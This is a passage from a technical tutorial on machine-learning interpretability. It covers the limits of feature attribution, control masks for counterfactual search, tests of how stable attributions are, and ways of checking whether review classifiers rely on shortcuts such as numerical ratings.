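Watson and colleagues object that Mothilal and colleagues assume the features are independent. This assumption can greatly affect the scores. If x₂ and x₃ always have the same value in real data, only four combinations occur, and only (1, 1, 1) belongs to class 1. x₁ and x₂ then both have a sufficiency of 1/2 and a necessity of 1, so the scores no longer distinguish them, even though one has four times the weight of the other. Anyone who reports sufficiency or necessity should therefore state which combinations of features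 they considered.

### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can provide no reliable information about what happens when a feature changes. Near the input, the classifier's output could rise, fall or stay flat as the feature increases, and the feature's score could be the same in each case.

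An example with one feature shows why. Take two classifiers, A and B, which predict the positive class when their output is at least 0.9:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 1.75x up to x = 0.8, and 1.4 − 2(x − 0.8) beyond it

With an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness requires the scores to add up to this difference, and there is only one feature, so integrated gradients gives it a score of 1 in both cases. But A flips if x falls below 0.9, while the nearest flip for B is above 1.05. The score can't show which way to move x, but the gradient at the input can, since it is 1 for A and −2 for B.

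#### The formal statement

The theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X is drawn from the baseline distribution. A single baseline input is a special case.
- Linearity: if f is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score is the same as if its function were the whole model.

Choose an input x, a feature *j* and a distance δ. Let g₀ and g₁ be two ways the output could behave as feature *j* varies within δ of its current value, such as rising and falling. A test, h, looks at the attribution and gives the probability of deciding for g₁. Its specificity is the lowest probability of correctly deciding for g₀ among all models that behave like g₀ near the input. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly deciding for g₁ among all those that behave like g₁. Then for every test,

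specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing g₁ at random with probability τ gives a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ, and no test based on the attribution can do better.

Two conditions have to hold. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline distribution must lie more than δ from that value. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and most attributions identify a linear model's behaviour correctly.

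The proof generalises the example above. For any behaviour near the input and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both by adjusting its output between the input and the baseline. Two models with opposite behaviour can therefore receive the same score.

#### Consequences for guided search

The theorem shows that there is no guarantee that a mask based on integrated gradients contains the features whose change would flip the prediction, or that the sign of a score gives the right direction for the change. Integrated gradients may still work well on the classifiers that people train, because specificity and sensitivity are defined by the worst model in the model class. Changing the regions that Sobieski and colleagues chose with integrated gradients flipped more predictions than changing random strokes.

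Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For the simple family of models a·xⁿ − x, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time, for a range of baselines. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, and used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

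On images, every method performed close to chance, but each feature in those tests was a single pixel. A search that edits a fifth of the picture relies on the combined effect of thousands of pixels, so these results provide little evidence about it.

The plain gradient is an exception to the theorem only for small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it can always be used to distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one if δ is small enough. A counterfactual often requires a larger change, and then the gradient has no guarantee either.

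### Querying the classifier directly

Running the classifier on a changed input avoids the problem because it measures the behaviour directly instead of inferring it from a score. In the example with A and B, setting x to 1.1 gives 1.1 for A and 0.8 for B, so one query shows the direction of the change.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many queries are enough to find out whether a feature matters. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, and we want to detect a change of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. If the output changes by ε at one point, it must also change at nearby points, so a random query has a reasonable chance of finding some change. With *n* random queries, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

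1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. But the number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for ten features that may change together, so an attribution is still useful for suggesting which combinations to try first.

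A flip proves that the edit changes the class, but a search that finds no flip may have missed one. Failure is stronger evidence if the same search usually succeeds on other masks.

### The circular argument

If a search edits only the features that an attribution scores highest, a flip in the predicted class does not show that those features drove the decision. This common defense of attributions is circular because the search could not have flipped the class by editing any other features.

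In the three-feature rule, a gradient-guided search with a mask of one feature changes x₁ and flips the class. This shows that changing x₁ is enough at this input, but not that it is necessary, since changing x₂ and x₃ would also flip the class. If the analyst had started from a bad attribution that ranked x₂ and x₃ highest, the search would have flipped the class by changing those features, and the analyst could have used the same argument to wrongly confirm the attribution.

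To test the attribution's ranking, the analyst has to repeat the search with lower-scored features. Even if the search flips every decision with the top-scored mask, it might do the same with every other mask, so neither a high flip rate nor realistic edits show that the ranking is right.

### Control masks

The main controls use the same number of features as the top-scored mask, written *k* here:

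| Mask | If it flips the class as often as the top-scored mask |
|---|---|
| *k* random features, drawn several times | The ranking didn't help this search to flip the class |
| The *k* lowest-scored features | The scores don't separate useful features from useless ones, or the editor succeeds wherever it writes |
| *k* features from the complement (everything outside the top-scored mask) | Other features of the same number could have changed the decision |

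In a table with 20 features, a random mask of five contains at least one of the top five 81% of the time, so its success may be due to a top feature. A complementary mask avoids this problem because it is drawn only from features outside the top *k*. When *k* is half the number of features, the complement contains exactly *k* features, so only one such mask is possible.

Running the search once with the whole complement is also useful. This is the sufficiency test of Mothilal and colleagues applied to the full mask. If the class flips with all the top-scored features fixed, those features were not enough to keep it unchanged. Because the complement usually has more features, its flip rate isn't a fair comparison for the ranking.

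The masks have to match in more than size:

- The top-scored and lowest-scored masks must not overlap, which limits *k* to half the features. The word lists in iFlip's tests on short sentences broke this rule.
- In images, the control regions should have the same shape as the guided region, for example the same block of cells moved elsewhere. Song and colleagues' rectangles show how much shape can matter. By this standard, Sobieski and colleagues' comparison of square cells with brush strokes is imperfect.
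- In text, the control words should be of similar kinds. Otherwise a mask full of words like "the" will lose to almost any attribution.
- In tables, all masks should contain only features that the search is permitted to change.
- The editor, the number of attempts and the stopping rule should stay the same, and the editor must not write outside the mask.

Some searches enlarge the mask until the class flips, so nearly all of them eventually succeed. For these searches, the useful comparison is between the mask sizes at the first flip when features are added in order of score, in reverse order of score and in random order.

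The analyst should compare the masks on the same inputs. Suppose the top-scored mask flips 150 of 200 predictions and an equal-sized mask from the complement flips 120, with the following overlap:

| | Complement flips | Complement doesn't flip |
|---|---|---|
| Top-scored mask flips | 110 | 40 |
| Top-scored mask doesn't flip | 10 | 40 |

The ranking clearly helped, since 40 predictions flipped only with the top-scored features and 10 only with the others. But for 110 of the 150 successful counterfactuals, a different set of features would have worked as well. For those 110 inputs, the counterfactual shows that changing the listed features reverses the decision, but not that the decision depended on them alone.

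## Testing whether the attributions are stable across inputs

Control masks show whether a ranking was useful for one input, but not whether it would stay the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as correcting a typo in a review or adding a little noise to a photograph. If the ranking changes, the search gets a different mask, and two people with almost identical loan applications may receive different advice.

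"Stability" can refer to any of four comparisons, and each needs its own test:

| What changes | What should stay the same | Likely cause of a different attribution |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | The prediction | The classifier's slopes change quickly from point to point |
| The wording of a text | The meaning and the prediction | As above, or the classifier responds to the wording itself |
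| The classifier, retrained with another random seed | The training data and most predictions | The copies rely on different features |
| The attribution method | The classifier and the input | The methods measure different things |

A seed is the number that determines a network's random starting weights and usually the order of its training data. An attribution can still be correct for the classifier in use even if it changes when the classifier is retrained with a different seed. Such changes matter for claims about what any classifier trained on this data would rely on.

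### Three measures

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, compare attributions in two ways. Top-k overlap is the share of the *k* highest-scored features that two attributions have in common. Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole ranking. Without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of features and dᵢ is the difference between feature *i*'s two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

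Suppose four features score (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) at one input and (0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) at a neighbouring one. The top two features are the first and second at the first input, and the first and fourth at the second, so the top-2 overlap is 50%. The rank differences are 0, 2, 0 and 2, which gives Spearman's ρ = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. Two random sets of *k* features chosen from *n* share *k*/*n* of their members on average. This is also 50% here, so the observed overlap is no better than chance.

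The local Lipschitz estimate, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measures how fast the attribution *a* changes as the input moves:

L(x) = the largest value of ‖a(x) − a(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ within a distance ε of x

The two attributions above are √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28 apart. If the inputs are 0.1 apart, the ratio is 2.8, and the estimate is the largest ratio found. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used ε = 0.1 and searched for the neighbour with the largest ratio, using 200 evaluations per input (40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower). For categorical data, where a tiny step has no meaning, they compared each input only with nearby real examples.

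The estimate depends on the size of the scores, so multiplying an attribution by ten makes it look ten times less stable. Comparing methods therefore requires putting their scores on a common scale. A longer search can raise the estimate but never lower it, so the search budget should be reported too.

### Why the gradient turns while the output barely moves

A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each region and can jump at the border between regions. In an earlier example, a bank scores income and savings separately and approves anyone whose higher score reaches 5, so the output is max(x₁, x₂). Ann has scores of 4.01 and 4.00, and Ben has 4.00 and 4.01. The output is 4.01 for both, but the gradient is (1, 0) for Ann and (0, 1) for Ben. Their attributions are 1.41 apart and their inputs 0.0141 apart, a ratio of 100. If their inputs were half as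 far apart, the ratio would be 200.

A smooth function's attributions can also change a lot while its output barely changes, if the function curves sharply. With f = x₁ + 50·x₂², moving from (1, 0) to (1, 0.02) raises the output from 1 to 1.02, but the gradient goes from (1, 0) to (1, 2), so x₂ replaces x₁ as the feature with the larger gradient. A small step δ changes the output by about ∇f · δ and the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A small step at right angles to the gradient therefore leaves the output almost unchanged, even if Hδ is large. Ghorbani and colleagues checked this on 1,000 small photographs and found that the direction that changes the attribution fastest is often far from the one that changes the prediction fastest.

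Having many features makes the problem worse, because small changes add up. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a score g(w · x), where changing every feature by ε in the right direction changes the attributions in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights. If *d* weights are equal and their squares add up to 1, that sum is √d, which is 10 for 100 features and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. In this simple model, all the attributions change by the same factor, so the features keep their ranking. The ranking can change only in a network that combines several such units.

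### Experiments on photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP) on 512 photographs that a small image network had classified correctly. As a baseline, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels out of 255. The labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels were still in the top 1,000. Changes designed to disturb the attributions altered them more than the random changes did. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to disturb.

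The 30% overlap is well above the 2% that two random sets of 1,000 pixels would share in a 224 × 224 photograph, so much of the ranking survived. Random noise mainly rearranged the details of the maps and left their overall shape largely intact. A mask built from individual pixels would therefore change a lot, while one built from large cells, like the regions in the image experiments described earlier, would probably change less.

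Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, tested stability in the worst case. They searched for nearly invisible changes to a photograph that would make its attribution map resemble the map of an unrelated photograph, using 100 photographs for each of six attribution methods. An altered picture of a dog, for example, got a map resembling that of a cat. The network they explained, VGG-16, kept its prediction every time, and its outputs typically changed by about 0.001. They got comparable results on three other networks.

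These searches prove that an attribution can change almost arbitrarily without the prediction changing, but they don't show how often this happens to ordinary inputs. The random-noise baseline is better evidence of how often it does.

### Paraphrases

Small numerical steps don't suit text, so researchers reword it instead. To compare the two versions, an analyst first has to match up their words. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) turns an active sentence into a passive one, aligns the corresponding tokens and computes the rank correlation between their scores. For "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by the dog", this means comparing the two scores for "dog", even though the word moves from second place to last.

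Attributions for language models appear moderately stable. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.69 under paraphrase for its own attribution method, RISE, and a top-5 overlap of 86%. The highest-scored items were evidently more stable than the rest of the ranking, which helps a search that only uses the top of the list.

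*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar SHAP scores were across film reviews with the same label, then repeated the measurement on paraphrased versions. This provides little evidence about whether paraphrasing changes a review's attributions, because the measure compares different reviews with each other. Two positive reviews can praise a film for different reasons, so their attributions should differ. A direct test would compare each review's attributions with those of its paraphrase.

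### Retrained copies

Retraining a model tends to change the details of its attributions more than the broad pattern. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applies gradient attribution to neural networks that plan delivery routes, training four copies of each with different seeds. The most important stop was the same in two copies only about half the time. When the scores were grouped into families of features, the leading family matched across copies of the attention-based model in 95–99% of cases, but for some other models this fell to about 63%. On images, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also found that region rankings pooled over a dataset gave stable results across seeds, though individual maps can vary.

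*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that some of this instability is unavoidable when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. Suppose again that a loan table records income in pounds and in dollars. One copy of the model may happen to use the pounds and another the dollars. A ranking that is faithful to each copy has to change between them. A ranking that never changes is wrong for one of the copies, unless it leaves the two columns tied. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it puts every pair of features in order. (For integrated gradients the word means something else.)

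That paper's experiment used five copies of DistilBERT, a small transformer, trained on film reviews. Of the token pairs compared, 14.5% had an unstable order. The token scores came from the model's attention weights, so gradient scores may behave differently. Adding random noise to the weights of a finished model made 88% of pairs unstable, but the noise was much larger than the differences that training produces.

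Changing the type of model affects the attributions more than changing the seed does. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) made 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, of SHAP rankings from models that made the same predictions. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. Models of the same type mostly agreed with each other, but tree-based models often disagreed with linear ones. In one example, both types rated a defendant as high-risk, but the tree-based model's top feature was prior convictions and the linear model's was age. Each ranking could be correct for its own model, since models that agree on every case in a dataset may still differ on inputs that fall between those cases.

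### Disagreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, but nearly all thought raw scores from different methods couldn't be compared. Based on these concerns, the paper defines six measures of agreement, including top-k overlap, rank correlation and the share of top features that both methods select with the same sign.

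"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on tabular data, news articles and photographs. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This is expected because the plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to each feature, while the other two measure how much each feature's value contributes to the output.

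Some of the agreement figures are easy to misjudge without knowing how much agreement chance would produce. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on one tabular dataset that has only seven. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three members, so the overlap can't fall below 60%, and random rankings would average 71%. On news articles they compared the top 11 of about 44 words, where chance gives 25%, and the plain gradient and gradient × input had an overlap of 61%. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which scored large patches, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

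In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would trust. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Later work has mostly asked where the disagreement comes from. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces some misreadings to the choice of baseline, which can make a relevant feature look irrelevant, and to how software displays the scores. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, disagreement between methods is informative only if they explain the same output and use the same baseline, path and way of perturbing the input. A comparison of the plain gradient with SHAP doesn't meet these conditions. An analyst should therefore first check that both methods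 explain the same output at the same level of detail. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the classifier so that different methods agree. This can't help explain a classifier already in use, because the training changes it, and two methods can agree on a misleading answer.

### Why a stable attribution can be worthless

Attributions can be perfectly stable across inputs and still contain no information about the classifier. For example, a method that gives every applicant the ranking "income, savings, age", regardless of the classifier, has a top-k overlap of 100%, a rank correlation of 1 and, if the scores are fixed too, a Lipschitz estimate of 0.

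Real methods can have milder forms of this fault. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, using ten seeds. No token or position could help to predict the label, and the classifiers did no better than chance. Even so, when the sequences consisted of full stops and commas, the plain gradient on ModernBERT strongly favoured the first position, and integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. A preference for the first position makes the attributions of any two texts look alike. (The experiment can't fully separate the method from the model, since a network trained on random labels might really have a steep slope at the first position.)

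An attribution should also change when the classifier's behaviour changes. If a bank's model uses savings for applicants under 25 and income for everyone else, savings should rank above income for the first group and below it for the second. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own results. Their attribution maps differ between the two inputs because the network's slopes differ, and the gradient describes those slopes correctly at both inputs.

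Whether to smooth over such differences depends on the purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that a developer debugging a model may want every influence on the output, including unstable ones. Someone who wants to learn about the underlying subject needs the features that the model uses consistently. Both needs arise in a counterfactual search, because it uses the gradient at one input to find a change that flips the decision, but people will read the result as advice that applies to their situation more generally.

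### Different masks and different advice

A mask of the top-scoring features can change abruptly even when the scores barely change. If the fifth- and sixth-ranked features score 0.101 and 0.100, a tiny change can swap their order, which replaces one of the features in a five-feature mask.

Ann's one-feature mask contains income, so the search returns a recommendation to raise her income score by 0.99. Ben's contains savings, so his recommendation is to raise his savings score by 0.99. Both recommendations are correct, and each would also work for the other person with an increase of 1.00 instead of 0.99. The fault is that the search presents one of two almost equal options as the answer. Showing both would fix this without changing the attribution.

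The counterfactual search can add further instability. Gradient descent on the objective of Wachter and colleagues stops at a local minimum, a point that no small step improves, so two inputs on opposite sides of a ridge in the objective can end up at distant counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this. Slack and colleagues trained classifiers for which the usual search found counterfactuals at similar distances for two groups of people, but found much closer ones for one group after a small, fixed change to the input, in one case half a year of age. Across four search methods and two datasets, this change made the distance 1.8 to 20 times smaller, and the classifiers were about as accurate as normal ones.

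Slack and colleagues built these models on purpose. In their toy example, an ordinary classifier led both inputs to the same counterfactual. Their results show what an auditor could miss, but not how unstable the search usually is.

They also tested some defences on the crime dataset, where the largest effect had been 20-fold. Starting the search from a noisy copy of the input reduced it to 1.2-fold. They say this defence lowers accuracy, but the drop was in the manipulated classifiers, which they retrained against each defence. Adding noise to the search doesn't alter a classifier that hasn't been manipulated. Letting the search change fewer features also helped. Those features were the same for everybody, so the result supports a fixed mask more than one that an unstable attribution chooses for each person.

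Retraining can change the counterfactuals too. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) computed importance scores from counterfactuals for 100 students on each of four online courses. The scores varied much more across five classifiers trained with different seeds than across five runs of the explanation method on one classifier.

### Smoothing and averaging

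SmoothGrad reduces the jumps by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input. With noise of σ = 0.1 and enough copies, Ann's scores become (0.53, 0.47) and Ben's (0.47, 0.53). The ratio of the change in attribution to the change in input falls from 100 to 5.6. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a general bound on this ratio, proportional to the largest gradient divided by σ, so doubling the noise halves the bound. But the top-ranked feature is still income for Ann and savings for Ben, so a one-feature mask is as unstable as before. Smoothing can show that two features are nearly tied, but the analyst still has to put both in the mask.

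Dombrowski and colleagues propose a cheaper method. They replace each ReLU with a rounded version, softplus, when they compute the attribution:

softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx))

A smaller β gives a rounder bend. The direction of the gradient can provably change by at most βC times the distance between two inputs, where C depends on the network's weights. This distance is measured along the surface on which the output stays constant. That path may be much longer than the straight line between the inputs, so similar inputs can still have different attributions. The method needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

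However, the attribution then describes a slightly different function. With β = 1, which worked well on the paper's photographs, the bank's rule would give Ann an output of 4.70 instead of 4.01, so the search should still check every flip on the original classifier.

Another option is to train a smoother classifier. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples have clearer gradient maps, whereas maps from ordinary networks need to be averaged over many nearby points. This training takes longer and usually reduces accuracy. It also produces a new classifier, so it is only an option before deployment.

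If attributions vary between seeds, an analyst can average them over several retrained copies, though each copy must be trained separately. The average is a fair summary of what the training procedure produces, but it may not describe any individual copy. For example, if half the copies use only income in pounds and half use only income in dollars, the average gives each column half the credit, although no copy uses both.

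### Certified guarantees

In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) offer a mathematical guarantee for a different kind of stability. They keep the features that an attribution selects, set all the others to zero and record the predicted class. They call the explanation stable if restoring some of the other features never changes that class.

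To get a guarantee, they replace the classifier with a smoothed one, which averages its predictions over many copies of the input. Each copy keeps any given feature with probability λ. If p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed classifier's two highest class probabilities on the selected features, then restoring up to

r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

other features can't change the class. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 and λ = 1/4, r is 1.4, so the guarantee covers one extra feature. With λ = 1/8 and the same probabilities it would cover two, but the classifier would see only an eighth of the input at a time. Accuracy falls as λ does, and in their tests an older image network, ResNet50, suffered more than transformers. Each prediction also took 64 runs of the classifier. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier.

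Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, drop the requirement that the class never changes. They restore random sets of up to *r* features and count how often the class stays the same. This works on the original classifier. To estimate the true share to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, they need

N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random sets. An error of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 185 sets, and an error of 5 points takes 738. If the class survives in every one of just 59 sets, one can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of all such sets would change it. That still leaves room for rare exceptions, unlike the guarantee of Xue and colleagues.

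Both certificates concern whether the selected features are enough to keep the predicted class, and both test this on inputs with missing parts, which a classifier may handle oddly. Neither guarantees that a similar input would get a similar attribution, that the ranking is right or that a counterfactual is stable. The kind of stability tested affects which methods appear more stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found LIME and SHAP less stable than gradient methods when the input changed slightly, while Jin and colleagues found them more stable on photographs when features were restored. Xue and colleagues point out that an explanation that selects every feature is always stable by their definition.

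### A test protocol

The studies above don't agree on a standard procedure, but their methods can be combined into one:

1. **Fix the comparison.** Use the same output, baseline and number of features, *k*, as the counterfactual search. Top-k overlap at that *k* shows directly how much of the mask would change.
2. **Sample neighbours.** Change the features by amounts too small to matter, such as rounding or measurement error. Discard neighbours with a different predicted class, but report how many there were. The formula of Jin and colleagues works for any yes/no outcome, so 185 random neighbours are enough to estimate, to within 10 points, how often the overlap is acceptable. For a claim about a whole dataset, use 185 random inputs with one neighbour each.
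3. **Reword texts.** Ten paraphrases per text is a reasonable start. Check that each keeps its meaning and its predicted class, and align the words before comparing scores.
4. **Retrain only if the claim needs it.** A statement about one deployed classifier requires no other seeds. For a statement about the training data or procedure, five copies are a minimum and ten are better. Five copies give ten pairs, but the pairs share models and so aren't independent.
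5. **Measure the floor and the ceiling.** The floor is the average overlap between unrelated inputs of the same class, which exposes methods that give everyone a similar ranking. The ceiling is the overlap between two runs on the same input, which is below 100% if the method uses random noise.
6. **Set the threshold before looking at the neighbours.** Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warn that no single value suits every application. Suppose a table has 20 features and the mask has five. Random masks would overlap by 25%. If unrelated applicants overlap by 45% and repeated runs by 95%, one might require that at least 80% of neighbours keep four of the five features. With 185 neighbours, the observed share then has to be at least 90% to allow for sampling error. If unrelated applicants already overlapped by 80%, passing this test would mean little.
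7. **Follow the changes into the counterfactual.** Run the search on about 20 of the neighbours and apply each resulting edit to the original input. If the edits differ but nearly all of them flip the original too, the person has several valid options and should see more than one. If many of them fail, the advice depends on details too small to matter, and the search should aim further beyond the boundary or start from several points.

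## Moving from single inputs to a claim about the classifier

An explanation of how the classifier labeled one film review covers only that decision. Developers and auditors usually want to know something broader, such as whether the classifier relies on the numerical ratings ("7/10") that some reviewers include in their text. Pooling many explanations can suggest which feature to suspect, but testing the suspicion requires an experiment on new inputs.

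### Why averages hide features

The simplest way to pool attributions is to average each feature's score over a dataset. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reviews contain a rating. The 25 high ratings each score +2 (towards "positive"), and the 25 low ones each score −2. The word "film" appears in 900 reviews and scores 0.2 each time.

| Way of averaging | Ratings | "film" |
|---|---|---|
| Signed scores, all reviews | 0 | 0.18 |
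| Absolute scores, all reviews | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Absolute scores, only reviews that contain the feature | 2.00 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the high and low ratings cancel out. Taking absolute values prevents this, but "film" still ranks first because 95% of the reviews have no rating and contribute zero. The last row shows how much ratings matter when they occur. In this ranking, however, a word found in a single review can come first by chance, so the analyst should set a minimum count and report how common each feature is.

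Scores can also be larger on some inputs than on others, so a few inputs can dominate the average. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, avoid this by pooling ranks, counting how often a feature is among an input's highest-scored tokens.

None of these methods groups features automatically. "4/10", "7/10" and "10/10" are different tokens, each rarer than ratings as a whole, so a person has to notice that they are all ratings.

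### The rating shortcut in film reviews

Ross and colleagues noticed the ratings while reading MiCE's edits of IMDB reviews. One review praised a film's acting and characters and ended with "7/10". MiCE changed the rating to 4/10, and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, although the text still praised the film.

To look for a pattern, they pooled the edits that changed at most 5% of a review, which left 902 of 5,000. For each token they calculated

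removal ratio = (share of all removed tokens) / (share of all tokens in the original reviews)

and a similar ratio for insertions. If "4/10" makes up 0.01% of the original tokens and 1% of the removed ones, its ratio is 100. A common word like "the" might make up 5% of the original tokens and 2% of the removed ones, a ratio of 0.4. Ross and colleagues left out tokens that occurred fewer than ten times, and ranked the rest separately for each contrast class. These had the highest ratios:

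| Contrast class | Tokens removed | Tokens inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| Negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

Nine of the twenty entries are ratings or bare numbers. The token "4" appears among both the removals and the insertions, so it was important to separate the two directions. Ross and colleagues concluded that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review that contains a rating.

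The ratios depend on how the edits were made as well as on the classifier. The gradient determined which words to mask, and the editor was trained on the same reviews, so it might write a low rating into a "negative" review whether or not the classifier uses ratings. Keeping only small edits probably also favours ratings, since changing one token can reverse a rating. The ranking is a good reason to suspect that the classifier relies on ratings, but it doesn't show how often they decide the prediction.

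### Changing only the rating

The direct test is to change only the rating in held-out reviews and count how often the classifier's prediction changes. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did this with a BERT classifier trained on 5,000 IMDB reviews, using 100 test reviews that contained a rating.

| Change to the rating | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Delete it | 9% |
| Replace it with 10 minus the rating | 34% |
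| Set it to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% |

With 100 reviews, the last two figures have a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points. They support the claim that this classifier uses ratings. But 62 of the 100 predictions survived even the most contradictory rating, so it would be wrong to say that the classifier generally ignores the text when a rating is present. (Ross and colleagues studied a different classifier, which may rely on ratings more or less than this one.)

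Judging by the attributions alone, the classifier would have seemed to depend more on the rating. A number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scored tokens in 64% of the reviews with the plain gradient and 78% with integrated gradients, compared with 1.7% for random scores. Yet deleting the rating flipped only 9% of the predictions, presumably because the rest of the review usually supported the same prediction.

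Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't report a control edit for the ratings, and a reviewer should ask for one. A well-matched control changes the same token but not what it implies, for example by replacing 8/10 with 7/10. If this edit flips 2% of the predictions and reversing the rating flips 34%, the direction of the rating explains most of the effect. A second control could change another number in the review, such as the film's running time. The test reviews should not include any that were used to form the hypothesis.

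The test on a classifier of offensive tweets included a fairly weak control, masking a random token, which flipped 1.8% of predictions. Masking "you" flipped 13.6%, and masking "white" flipped 33.3%.

Some shortcuts are patterns rather than individual words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suspected that a question-answering model relied on the form "Is X the same as Y?". They rewrote such questions as "Is X different from Y?", which should have reversed every answer, but only 23% changed. Rewriting them as "Is X and Y the same?" should have changed no answers, but 10% changed.

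The claim should also include how common the feature is. If 5% of all reviews contain a rating, and reversing it changes the classifier's decision on 34% of those, then reversing ratings changes 1.7% of all decisions. Whether relying on the rating is a fault depends on the task. A rating is good evidence of a reviewer's opinion, but it is a shortcut if the developer wants to classify reviews by the meaning of their text.

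### UNMASK

*UNMASK* starts from the training data instead of from attributions. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, describe a procedure that uses no gradients to find or verify shortcuts:

1. Show a language model, GPT-4o, batches of training texts without their labels, and ask for superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
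2. Merge duplicates and repair faulty programs.
3. Run the programs on the labelled data. Keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
4. Check whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the correct label is different.
5. Have GPT-4o edit texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The program checks the removal, and a second language model checks the label.
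6. Compare the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after. The pattern counts as a verified shortcut if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

The main test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, of which ten remained after step 3. Step 6 verified nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows four of these patterns. The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern is associated with its label in the data, with 1 meaning no association.

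| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability, in points | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implies | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
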